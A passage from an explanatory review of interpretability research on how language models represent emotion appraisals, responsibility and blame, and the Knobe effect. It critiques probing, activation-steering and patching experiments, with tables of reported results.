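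If two directions are exact opposites, holding one fixed leaves nothing of the other. This could be a problem for pleasantness and unpleasantness, which are nearly opposites. A push that raises pleasantness while holding unpleasantness fixed contains only what the two ratings don't share, and it would be odd to call that pleasantness. In a more general version of the formula, Tak and colleagues choose which appraisals to hold fixed, so they could have chosen not to fix unpleasantness, but they don't list their choice for each experiment.

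The general version can also change several appraisals together. It adds the directions for the appraisals to raise, subtracts those for the appraisals to lower, and then removes any overlap with those to hold fixed. In the two-dimensional example, raising pleasantness and lowering other-agency gives (1, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.8). This raises the pleasantness reading by 0.4 and lowers the other-agency reading by 0.4.

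### Steering towards guilt, anger, joy and pride

Tak and colleagues added these directions to the hidden state at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, at strengths of 1, 2 and 4. They then counted how often the model chose each emotion for the descriptions it had originally labelled correctly. These counts changed more at higher strengths.

| Change at layer 9 | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness up | More joy and pride |
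| Pleasantness down | More sadness, guilt and anger |
| Other-agency up | More anger |
| Other-agency down | More guilt |
| Pleasantness up, other-agency up | More joy |
| Pleasantness up, other-agency down | More pride, and joy disappears |
| Pleasantness down, other-agency up | More anger |
| Pleasantness down, other-agency down | More guilt and fear, and anger disappears |

The most convincing evidence comes from changing more than one appraisal at once. Raising pleasantness alone made both joy and pride more common, but a crude push towards "good" would also do that. When the researchers lowered other-agency as well, only pride remained, which makes sense if the model now treats the good event as the writer's own doing. Predictability also had the expected effects. When the researchers combined a push towards unpredictability with changes in pleasantness, surprise replaced pride, and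 fear became more common relative to anger.

The result for guilt is less clear than it looks in the table. Lowering other-agency rules out other people as the cause, but circumstances, such as the student's fever, could still be the cause, and in that case the theory predicts sadness rather than guilt. So a push that lowers other-agency and leaves self-agency unchanged should produce sadness at least as readily as guilt.

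Tak and colleagues illustrate their idea with this contrast. A student who could have done better by studying more feels guilty, and one who could not have done better feels sad. But they report steering results only for pleasantness, other-agency and predictability, so they don't show that steering self-agency turns sadness into guilt.

The model also tends to overuse guilt. It chose guilt for 770 of the 6,600 descriptions, including 163 of the 550 descriptions of trust, although only 275 writers had reported guilt. When a push makes anger less likely, the model may choose guilt simply because it is the next most likely answer.

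### Why steering failed in the other layers

The table sets the steering results beside the other measurements in Llama 3.2 1B.

| | Before layer 9 | Layers 9 to 11 | After layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the emotion with a linear probe | Poor at first, then improving | Accuracy peaks at layer 10 | No further gain |
| Copying attention output between runs | Little transfer | The emotion transfers | Little transfer |
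| Reading appraisals with linear probes | Poor at first, then improving | Levels off around layer 10 | Still strong |
| Similarity of appraisal and emotion directions | Highest | Falling | Near zero in the last layer |
| Steering on appraisals | Answers change, but often not as the theory predicts | Answers change as predicted | Little effect |
| Steering directly on emotions | Little effect | Starts to work | Works, especially with strong pushes |

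Tak and colleagues suggest that their interventions failed in early layers either because the middle layers overwrite the changes or because appraisals don't yet have a linear form in the early layers. The second explanation fits better, because strong early interventions changed the model's answers in the wrong way, and raising pleasantness made joy and pride less common. If the middle layers had overwritten the changes, the answers should have stayed the same.

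But the second explanation is hard to square with the similarity between appraisal and emotion directions. The researchers measured it with the cosine,

similarity = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

where v is an appraisal direction and w an emotion direction from the classifier. A value of 1 means that the two point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they are opposites. The similarities matched the theory in every layer. They were strongest in the early layers, where the probes read worst, and faded to almost nothing by the last. Tak and colleagues conclude that appraisals form a foundation for the model's emotion representations and that this structure disappears as processing continues.

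The early similarity may instead come partly from how the probes are trained. Both kinds of probe train on the same descriptions, and the ratings and labels are correlated because writers who felt joy rate their events as pleasant. Two probes that fit correlated targets on the same examples will have similar weights even if the hidden states contain nothing useful, because both fit the same chance patterns. Researchers could check this by shuffling the hidden states among the descriptions and training both probes again. Any similarity that remains must come from the correlation between ratings and labels. Tak and colleagues report no such check, so the similarity in early layers is weak evidence that appraisals serve as a foundation.

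Their account of the late layers is stronger. In those layers the appraisal directions are at right angles to the emotion directions, and pushing along them has little effect. The size of the pushes can't fully explain this. Hidden states usually grow from layer to layer, which makes a push of fixed length relatively smaller, but pushes of the same lengths along the emotion directions still worked well there. After layer 11 the model's answer still depends on something like an emotion signal, while the appraisal signals remain readable but no longer affect it. This is what one would expect if the model used appraisals to choose an emotion around layers 9 to 11 and did not use them afterwards.

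### A simpler explanation for the steering

Even at layer 9, steering could succeed without the model using an appraisal. The appraisal and emotion directions still overlap at that layer, so adding the pleasantness direction probably adds some of the joy direction too, and the model may answer "joy" for that reason alone. The isolation formula removes the other appraisal directions from the added vector, but not the emotion directions. This would also explain why steering fails in the late layers, where the appraisal and emotion directions no longer overlap.

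Researchers could test this by subtracting the emotion directions from the push as well. If the remaining push toward other-agency still produced anger, later parts of the model would have to be turning the appraisal into the emotion. Researchers could also steer on an emotion and see whether the appraisal readings in later layers change. This would test the possibility, which Tak and colleagues raise, that emotions influence appraisals.

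The experiments don't show that the model needs appraisals either. The ablations removed whole attention and feed-forward outputs, which contain much more than appraisals. Removing only the other-agency direction would be a more direct test.

Tak and colleagues also don't report the usual control of steering with a random direction of the same length. This is not a serious problem for the main pattern, because opposite pushes had opposite and sensible effects, which random disturbance would be unlikely to produce. A bigger worry is that the model always had to choose one of 13 emotions, so a push that left it unable to write a sensible sentence could still have counted as a success.

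They recommend testing a model's other abilities after steering. In later work on emotions and personality traits, Ala N. Tak and co-authors found that even steering models towards joy made them less robust to false information in prompts and lowered their privacy awareness.

The method also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction that researchers can follow as far as they like. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes emotions as lying along a curve, with joy and anger towards opposite ends. If so, a straight push from one to the other may take the model through states it never enters when it reads ordinary text. The strongest pushes, which produced the most striking shifts, are the most likely to do this.

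### What the discarded descriptions could show

Restricting the analysis to cases where a small model and the writer chose the same label out of 13 probably makes the results look better than they are. Those descriptions are likely to be typical ones, in which the emotion and its usual appraisals occur together, so a probe trained on them can appear to detect agency while partly detecting anger. The filter also removed nearly all the shame and trust cases and most of the sadness cases. The sadness cases are needed to check whether the guilt result depends on agency.

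The discarded descriptions would make a better test. Llama 3.2 1B labelled 188 descriptions "anger" when their writers had felt sad. If the model infers emotions from appraisals, its hidden states should show higher other-agency for these than for the 162 sad descriptions it labelled correctly. If they don't, the model must produce "anger" some other way. Tak and colleagues already had the probes and data for this comparison.

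### Larger models

The emotion results cover ten models, but the appraisal probes and the appraisal steering cover only the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B. Tak and colleagues limited them to save computing power. They say their full set of experiments takes about 24 hours for a larger model on a graphics card with at least 40 gigabytes of memory, so repeating the appraisal work on an 8-billion-parameter model would take fairly little computing. Nobody appears to have published such a repeat. Llama 3.2 1B is tiny by the standards of 2026, and it matched writers' labels only 42% of the time. A larger model might represent appraisals more cleanly, or it might recognise so many kinds of event that it relies on appraisals less.

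Other researchers have followed up the emotion half of the study. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion signal in Qwen3 and Llama models also peaks in the middle of the network and is sharper in larger models. *From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) also analyses the mechanisms models use to recognise emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extends emotion steering to models that take images as well as text, and includes checks on Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

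The best layers for steering may differ between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's work on emotion vectors in two open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B. The two models had similar emotion representations but seemed to compute them differently, which affects where researchers should intervene. Steering on appraisals in a larger model might therefore require a new search for the right layers.

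These studies test emotions rather than appraisals. The closest follow-up on appraisals is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues, October 2026), which uses a similar isolation formula to study how models assign blame.

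## How models judge responsibility and blame

A teacher who tests her class on the wrong chapter causes her students to fail, but whether they should blame her depends on why she did it. She may have mixed up two syllabuses, her head of department may have ordered the change, or she may have known and not cared. The other-agency direction that Tak and colleagues found tracks how responsible someone else was, but they did not design it to distinguish between these cases.

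In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues looked inside models for the finer judgments involved in assigning responsibility and blame. They could detect most of these judgments, and altering the signals for two of them, about intention and duty, reliably changed the models' verdicts. It is much less clear that models rely on these signals when researchers don't intervene.

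### From causing harm to deserving blame

Psychologists who study attribution, the way people explain events and behaviour, usually treat blame as the last of several judgments. In Shaver's *The Attribution of Blame* (1985), an observer first asks whether a person caused a bad event. If so, the observer asks whether that person foresaw the outcome, intended it and acted freely, and finally whether they have a justification or an excuse.

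*Judgments of Responsibility* (Weiner, 1995) gives control a more central role. Weiner argues that people hold someone responsible when the cause lay in that person, the person could have controlled it, and there were no mitigating circumstances. He also studied how these judgments lead to feelings such as anger. *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) turns both theories into a rule-based computer program. Mao and Gratch note that Shaver's steps follow a strict order, while Weiner's don't have to.

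People can hold someone responsible for a harm without blaming them for it if the person has a good excuse or justification. *Attributions for Serious Illness* (Mantler, Schellenberg and Page, 2003) gives the example of a woman who kills her husband in his sleep. Observers will almost certainly hold her responsible for his death, but they may blame her less, or not at all, if he had sexually abused her and her children. The researchers also asked 222 students about a man who had AIDS or lung cancer. On scales from 4 to 28, the students gave him an average of 14.68 for control over his illness, 12.80 for responsibility and 10.25 for blame. Ratings should fall in this order if each judgment requires the one before it. Blame also came last in statistical models of how the ratings influenced one another, though all the ratings came from the same questionnaire.

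Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, drop the word "responsibility" as "hopelessly equivocal", because psychologists have used it for causality, duty, intention and blame itself. In their theory, an observer who knows who caused a bad event then decides whether that person did it intentionally. If so, the observer considers the person's reasons, such as self-defence, which reduces blame, or revenge, which increases it. If not, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the event and whether they could have, which includes both foreseeing it and being physically able to stop it.

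Malle and his co-authors have some direct evidence for the two paths. They told people, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people assume was an accident. People then revised their blame more slowly if they learned Eric's reason than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. The delay makes sense if learning a reason forces people to go back and take the other path. How much a fact matters therefore depends on the path. Whether Eric could have avoided hitting Monica is important if he slipped, but much less so if he meant to hurt her.

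### Five dimensions in a chain of command

Zhaoxin Yu and colleagues took five dimensions from these theories. They illustrate their questions with an artillery exercise. A general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings, A or B, and lets the platoon leader choose. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside A, but the platoon leader and the soldier who carries out the strike do. The platoon leader orders the strike on A anyway, and it injures the workers.

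The table gives the definition of each dimension and one reasonable way to apply it.

| Dimension | What it asks | General | Platoon leader | Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Did they perform the action deliberately? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntariness | Did they act free of coercion, authority and pressure? | Yes | Partly: a strike was compulsory, but A was not | No |
| Foreknowledge | Did they know what would happen, or should they have? | No, unless the general should have checked | Yes | Yes |
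| Controllability | Were they able in practice to prevent it? | Yes, by naming B | Yes, by choosing B | Perhaps, by refusing to fire |
| Obligation | Did they have a duty to prevent it? | Yes, as commander | Yes, as the one choosing the target | Less clear |

The platoon leader deserves the most blame, because the platoon leader knew about the workers and had a safe alternative. The general bears some responsibility as the commander but probably deserves little blame, because ignorance is an excuse. The soldier foresaw the injuries but was following an order. According to Mao and Gratch, coercion moves some or all of the responsibility to whoever applies it. Here it moves from the soldier to the platoon leader but not to the general, whose order left the choice of building open.

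"Intention" in this table means intending the action, not the harm. All three people acted deliberately, and nothing suggests that any of them wanted to injure the workers. Mao and Gratch, drawing on Weiner, say that judgments of responsibility depend on whether the person intended the outcome. So if a model has a signal for intention in the table's sense, that signal represents whether someone acted on purpose, not whether they meant harm.

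The list also omits reasons. Foreknowledge and voluntariness cover the excuses of not knowing and having no choice. But the abused wife acted knowingly and deliberately, and her reasons for acting reduce her blame. On Malle's account, how much blame an intentional harm deserves depends on the person's reasons.

### Agreement with two experts

The researchers' benchmark, SAB-Bench, has two parts. The first consists of vignettes built from 11 templates, most of them taken from earlier psychological research. In one template, a car hits a cyclist during a driving test; in another, someone orders a dish that gives a companion an allergic reaction. The researchers varied details such as who knew what and who acted deliberately. The second part consists of short stories that a language model adapted from real quarrels on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. All the questions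 are about characters in the stories, not the model itself. Each asks how responsible one character is, or how much blame they deserve, and offers four answers: no, low, medium or high.

Two psychology experts independently answered 8,800 questions in Chinese and English. They chose the same answer 86.8% of the time, and the researchers kept only the 7,639 questions on which the experts agreed. The guidelines told the experts to consider knowledge, control and duty, and for blame also whether the person acted intentionally and voluntarily. The experts' answers therefore follow the theory partly because the guidelines told them to apply it.

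Of 32 models, xAI's Grok-4.3 agreed with the experts most often, giving the same answer 58.00% of the time, averaged over responsibility and blame. Always giving the most common answer would score about 41% on responsibility. The researchers also measured how closely each model's ranking of the characters in a vignette matched the experts' ranking, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. Grok-4.3 scored 0.627.

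Agreement increased with size among the 23 open models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 120 billion parameters. The logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy and 81% of the variation in rank correlation, although the larger models also differed in their training. The closed models included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, so the strongest current models would probably do better.

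On average, models matched the experts' exact answers less often for blame (39.82%) than for responsibility (43.10%), but they ranked the characters more accurately for blame (0.400 against 0.348). A model that rated everyone's blame one step lower than the experts did would produce this pattern, but so could other errors. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found a tendency to blame less in medical cases. Models agreed closely with people on how responsible patients were for their behaviour, but tended to avoid saying that a patient was at fault for being deprived of a kidney.

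Models also did much worse when one character had authority over another. Grok-4.3's rank correlation for responsibility was 0.665 for people without such ties, 0.320 in chains of command, and 0.231 for pairs such as a supervisor and an intern. The artillery exercise belongs to one of the two harder groups.

The models averaged 41.93% accuracy when told to go through the five dimensions before answering, slightly below the 43.13% they averaged with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also wrote a fixed rule that worked out an answer from the labelled values of all five dimensions. It matched the experts on 46.91% of the blame questions and 33.52% of the responsibility questions. The rule may be a poor one, but the experts' judgments probably also depend on details that five yes-or-no values leave out, such as how likely the harm was.

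### Reading the dimensions

The internal experiments used five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each model reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers took the hidden state from which the model predicted the answer word, such as "high". They trained a separate probe for each dimension and layer to predict whether that dimension was present.

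The researchers sorted the vignettes into eight types, trained each probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. For example, a probe trained on stories that included traffic accidents, allergic reactions and military strikes had to classify a story about a drowning. They scored each probe by averaging its accuracy on cases where the dimension was present and its accuracy on cases where it was absent, so guessing gives 50%.

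Intention and obligation were the easiest to read, with accuracy close to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models. Foreknowledge was harder, especially in the two smallest models, and results for voluntariness and controllability varied by model. Accuracy generally rose from the early to the middle layers and stayed high. These figures combine the vignettes with the Reddit stories. The researchers split the Reddit stories at random, so the figures come only partly from the harder test.

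To check whether the probes were relying on wording alone, the researchers trained a classifier on short strings of letters from the story, without any hidden states. The probes outperformed this classifier at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smallest, where they may have detected little more than vocabulary.

Even in the larger models, a probe for obligation could score well by detecting who is in charge, because a character's role in the vignettes determines whether they have a duty. For example, a parent has a duty to supervise a child, and an advisor to supervise a student. Testing the probe on new types of story wouldn't reveal this, because a supervisor in a laboratory is much like a supervisor in a company. Better test cases would separate duty from rank, such as a stranger on a beach who has promised to watch someone's child. Intention is less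 open to this problem, because the researchers varied it independently of role in all the vignettes except those about chains of command.

Models also don't seem to make full use of the obligation information that probes find in them. Qwen3 8B is one of the models in which obligation was readable at close to 90%. Yet when it judged the responsibility of a supervisor and a subordinate, its rankings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.057). The correlation was higher for blame (0.309).

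### Pushing a judgment up or down

The researchers steered the models to test whether the dimensions affect the answer. They used nearly the same isolation formula as Tak and colleagues to remove from each dimension's direction what the other four directions could reproduce. They then added the result to the hidden state at one of five depths in the network as the model answered. Every story ends badly, so strengthening any of the five dimensions should make a character look more responsible and blameworthy, and weakening it should do the opposite.

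A question counted as a success only if every possible push changed the model's answer in the intended direction. If a model had answered "medium" about the soldier, pushing intention up had to produce "high" and pushing it down had to produce "low" or "no". If the original answer was "no" or "high", only one push was possible.

Each push also had to change the answer more than either of two control pushes of the same length did. One control used a random direction, and the other used a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels.

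A setting, meaning one dimension, model, judgment and depth, passed only if significantly more than half of the questions succeeded in each of the three comparisons. For N questions with S successes, the researchers computed how likely at least S successes would be if each question had an even chance:

p = Σ (N choose j) / 2ᴺ, summed from j = S to N

The test required p < 0.01, so with 1,000 questions, at least 538 answers would have to move in the predicted direction. A push that moved 45% of the answers that way and none the other way would fail, even though it clearly had an effect. A failed setting is therefore only weak evidence that the push did nothing. A narrow pass is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because the test treats questions about the same story as independent.

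Of the 50 settings, 33 passed at 60% of the network's depth, compared with 6 at 20% and 9 at the last layer. The passes were spread unevenly across the dimensions, as the table shows.

| Dimension | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Close to 90% in the three larger models | Passed for both judgments in all five models at 60% and 80% depth |
| Obligation | Close to 90% in the three larger models | Passed for both judgments in all five models at 60% and 80% depth |
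| Foreknowledge | Weaker, especially in the two smallest models | Passed for both judgments in the Llama models, but only for responsibility in the Qwen models |
| Voluntariness | Varied between models | Passed at some middle layers in every model |
| Controllability | Varied between models | Passed least often, at isolated layers |

Intention and obligation account for 20 of the 33 passes at 60% depth. The other three dimensions passed in 13 of their 30 settings.

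The Qwen result for foreknowledge is the opposite of what one would expect. Ignorance is a classic excuse, so it should reduce blame at least as much as responsibility, and the researchers based their own fixed rule on that assumption. But the test is strict, so foreknowledge may still affect blame in these models without changing enough answers to pass.

The gap for controllability is more serious if models are expected to judge as people do in Weiner's theory. Malle's theory could partly explain it, because in that theory the ability to prevent an event matters mainly when the event was unintentional. But the same is true of obligation, which passed in every model. The isolation formula may have removed much of the controllability signal, for instance if characters in these stories who can prevent something also tend to be acting freely.

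Studies of models' answers also suggest that models give too little weight to what someone could have done. Sun and colleagues found that control is one of the appraisals models predict worst. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) had ten models assign responsibility to members of a team. People consider both how much effort someone made and how much they could have made, but the models relied mainly on force. This difference appeared only when the team failed, which makes it relevant to SAB-Bench, where all the stories are about things going wrong.

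### The dimension or the answer

When a model is about to answer "high" for the platoon leader, its hidden state must contain something that makes "high" the likely next word. If the model tends to give higher ratings to people who act deliberately, a probe for intention can improve its score by detecting the upcoming answer. The probe's direction would then partly mean "give a higher answer", so adding it would raise the rating whether or not the model used intention to reach its judgment.

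The two controls do not rule out a direction that simply means "higher", because such a direction would outperform both. A random direction contains almost no information about the answer, and a probe trained on shuffled labels has no consistent signal to learn it from.

The isolation formula gives some protection, because anything the five directions share is partly removed from each. Suppose each direction is an equal mix of a shared push towards a higher answer, u, and a part of its own, e₁ to e₅, all of length 1 and at right angles. Isolating the first direction gives

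(u + e₁) − ⅕[(u + e₂) + (u + e₃) + (u + e₄) + (u + e₅)] = 0.2u + e₁ − 0.2(e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅)

When both are scaled to length 1, the part along u falls from 0.71 to 0.18. Most of the answer signal is gone, but a push of length 8, the strength used in the main experiment, would still move the state about 1.5 towards a higher answer. More of the signal would remain if a dimension's direction contained more of it than the others did. Training a sixth probe on the model's own answers and removing its direction too would address this directly.

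The results at different depths partly support this objection and partly count against it. After the last layer, the model does little more than convert the hidden state into scores for the next word, so no processing remains that could turn a judgment about intention into one about blame. In the nine settings that passed at that layer, the push must have acted on the answer almost directly. But the answer should also be most explicit there, so steering should have worked best at the last layer if the probes had mostly learned the answer. Instead, it worked much better in the middle layers. Part of that difference may arise because hidden states grow from layer to layer, which weakens later pushes.

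The results for Llama 3.2 1B look the most suspicious. Tak and colleagues found that appraisal pushes in this model had little effect on emotions after layer 11 of 16, but intention and obligation pushes still changed its judgments at layer 12, and several dimensions passed even at layer 16. These pushes were at least twice as long as those Tak and colleagues used, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

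As a more direct check, the researchers repeated the whole experiment at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The probes read the dimensions at least as well there, with an average accuracy of 73.8%, against 71.1% at the moment of answering. Of the five models, only Qwen3 8B had a lower average at the earlier point. So the probes do not depend on the model having just settled on a word, or having written "the general did not know" a few lines earlier. However, the prompt already contains the question, and a model may lean towards an answer before it starts to reason.

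Steering at this earlier point worked less well. The researchers changed the hidden state at that one token, then let the model write out its reasoning and answer as usual. Some settings still passed, mostly in the middle layers of the Llama models, but unevenly across models and dimensions. In those settings, the effect of the change lasted through the model's reasoning, so steering did more than alter the final word. In the others, the original result may have depended on steering right next to the answer, or the effect of a small change at one token may have faded as the model wrote.

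The model's written reasoning could help tell these apart. If a push towards foreknowledge changes how the model represents what the general knew, the model should start writing that the general was aware of the workers. If the reasoning stays the same and only the verdict gets harsher, the push probably acts on the verdict.

Even if a direction doesn't contain the answer, the model might not normally use it. With the same kind of step-by-step prompt, the blame rankings of the two smallest models had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.011 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.010 for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B). Yet pushing both models along the intention and obligation directions changed their judgments as predicted. These models may contain usable information about intention but mostly not use it until someone amplifies it.

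*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) steered models towards anger and then asked them about legal cases. When the models reasoned before answering, they tended to assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment, as angry people do. Without reasoning, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. Steering along intention might therefore increase blame partly through anger, which none of the five dimensions measures.

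To show that a signal such as foreknowledge mediates blame, researchers would have to keep it from changing when the story changes. They could rewrite the artillery story so that the general does know about the workers, which should raise the model's answer from, say, "low" to "high". They would then run the revised story while holding the foreknowledge signal at its value from the original. If the answer stayed at "low", the change in the story affects blame through that signal. If it still rose to "high", the story must affect blame in another way. The steering experiments only add to or subtract from a signal, so they don't show which result would occur.

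## Why harmful side effects look intentional to models

Theories of blame hold that people judge whether an act was intentional before they judge blame. But people's judgments about intention also seem to depend on whether the outcome was good or bad. If the same is true of models, a signal that researchers label "intention" may partly represent harm.

### The chairman and the environment

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who approves a plan that will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said he had harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read a version in which the plan helps the environment, and only 23% of them said he had helped it intentionally. This tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional more often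 when it is harmful than when it is helpful is known as the Knobe effect.

The effect is large and has replicated well. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) presented the chairman's case to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Among those who read that he caused harm, 90.5% said he did so intentionally, compared with 7.5% among those who read that he helped. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants gave the harmful chairman an average of 5.18 for blame and the helpful chairman an average of 2.44 for praise.

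The chairman states the same attitude in both versions. Knobe proposes that people's moral evaluation of the side effect shapes their judgment of whether it was intentional, and *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non Autistic* describes this as still the leading account. Knobe's account reverses the order in Shaver's and Malle's theories, in which people judge intention before they assign blame.

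*Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015) found some evidence for the reversed order, in which blame comes before the judgment of intent. Participants rated how intentional various side effects were, and later rated their own emotional reactions and how much blame or credit the person deserved. For harmful side effects, blame mediated the link between emotion and intention more strongly than intention mediated the link between emotion and blame. This is a statistical analysis of ratings, so it can't establish which judgment people made first.

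Psychologists also disagree about the role of emotion. Ngo and colleagues think that emotion raises ratings of intention for harm, and that people deny intention for help when they think few others would act that way. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* (2017) also argues that moral considerations influence judgments of intention, but not through emotion. Others reject the reversal and think people infer different attitudes in the two cases. For example, someone might think that the chairman had to decide to accept the harm but had no reason to think about the help.

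### Before and after finetuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (October 2025), Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli tested open models for the effect and tried to remove it. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with finetuned versions of the same models, which were trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

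They used 80 scenarios from Ngo and colleagues' study, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths. Each model answered every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in Ngo and colleagues' first experiment, and the researchers varied how random its choice of words was. They measured the effect as

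gap = average rating for harmful side effects − average rating for helpful side effects

The table gives the results, with those of 22 people who had rated 20 of the same scenarios in an earlier study.

| | Gap before finetuning | Harmful, after | Helpful, after | Gap after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
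| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

All six finetuned models show the effect. The researchers tested significance as if the 283 runs were 283 participants. This overstates the certainty, because the runs are samples from one model and the real variation comes from the 40 scenarios of each kind. Even so, gaps this large in all six models are unlikely to be due to chance.

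The gap grows with model size in the Gemma family but not in the two Llama models. The gap alone also doesn't show that Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma 9B rate even helpful side effects above 6, whereas people tend to deny that these are intentional. Finetuning raised the ratings for both help and harm in five of the six models. In the sixth, Gemma 27B, it lowered the ratings for help.

Testing a neutral side effect would help show whether a model raises its intentionality rating for harm, lowers it for help, or both. Ngo and colleagues included a neutral side effect in an experiment with people, who rated it as less intentional than harm but more intentional than help.

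### Whether finetuning teaches the effect

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that models learn the bias during finetuning. But the pretrained models may have shown no gap between harm and help because they couldn't do the task. Their average ratings for both all lay between 3.5 and 5.6. A model that picked numbers from 0 to 10 at random would average 5 for both and also show no gap.

Other work gives good reason to suspect this. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked pretrained and finetuned models to rate people and situations. The pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B and a later version of Mistral 7B, gave invalid answers much more often. Many wrote text without choosing a number, or listed several options. *RBCorr* (2026) found that pretrained models also favour particular answer labels more than finetuned ones do, even with solved examples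 in the prompt.

Researchers could settle much of this with a simple control, asking the pretrained models to rate how intentionally a man acts when he pushes his rival off a ladder and when he trips and knocks him off it. If a model rates the push and the accident alike, its equal ratings for harmful and helpful side effects can't show whether it has a moral bias. Raimondi and colleagues' scenarios are all about side effects, so they don't include this comparison.

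Even a pretrained model that passed this control could have a hidden tendency that finetuning brings out. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this idea on 32 other biases, such as framing and anchoring. They finetuned two pretrained models on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data. So a bias that first becomes visible after finetuning may still get its pattern mainly from pretraining.

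The Knobe effect could work the same way, since the human writing that models learn from presumably contains the asymmetry. The small positive gaps in three of the larger pretrained models would fit this. Raimondi and colleagues show that finetuned models express the effect far more strongly than pretrained ones, but they don't show that the models learned it from the finetuning data. One could test this directly by finetuning each pretrained model on the other's data and then repeating the side-effect questions.

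### Patching in the pretrained model's hidden states

The researchers next looked for the layers responsible. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for harmful scenarios and for helpful ones, and took the difference. It was small throughout the pretrained models and large in the middle-to-late layers of the finetuned ones. But this difference includes every way a story about dead babies differs from one about a good outcome, as well as whether the model is about to give a higher or lower number.

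Patching is a stronger test because it changes the model's answers. For a chosen layer l, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the pretrained model on a scenario and save its hidden state after layer l.
2. Put that hidden state into the finetuned model in place of its own.
3. Run the finetuned model's remaining layers and record the rating.
4. Repeat for every scenario and compute the gap, then start again with another layer.

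Replacing activity at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 9B. Raimondi and colleagues take this as proof that the bias is located in a few layers and that replacing those layers' activity removes it.

The result doesn't support that conclusion. The hidden state is a running total, so replacing it at layer 20 discards everything the finetuned model computed in the first 20 layers. This leaves a hybrid with pretrained layers up to 20 and finetuned layers after that. Replacing it at the last layer leaves only one finetuned part, the final step that turns the hidden state into scores for the next word. That hybrid should answer much like the pretrained model, whose gap was small to begin with.

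If layer 5 alone produced the effect, patching at layer 5 would remove it, but so would patching at layer 6, 15 or 30, because each of these also discards what layer 5 computed. If every layer contributed equally, the gap would shrink gradually as the patch moved later, and would still end up small. The smallest gap could therefore be small whether one layer, several or all of them were responsible. The change in the gap from one layer to the next is more informative, because a sudden drop would suggest that finetuning had changed something important there.

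Reporting the smallest gap also makes patching look more effective, because it is the best result from dozens of layers. In all three models, this gap is smaller than the one in the fully pretrained model. A hybrid that gave every scenario a 5, or answered at random, would also have a gap of about zero. The average ratings after patching would help to rule this out, but Raimondi and colleagues report only the gaps.

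To test one layer, researchers could replace only the update that layer adds and leave the finetuned model's earlier computation unchanged. Tak and colleagues did something similar when they copied attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Researchers could also do the reverse, inserting a layer's finetuned update into a pretrained model that can answer rating questions. If the asymmetry then appears, that layer probably contributes to it.

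### What else the patch changed

Raimondi and colleagues tested the patched models on four general benchmarks and report only minor losses of around 1%. The average losses are roughly that size, but individual scores changed much more. The table shows two of the benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| | MMLU: pretrained | MMLU: finetuned | MMLU: patched | TruthfulQA: pretrained | TruthfulQA: finetuned | TruthfulQA: patched |
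|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
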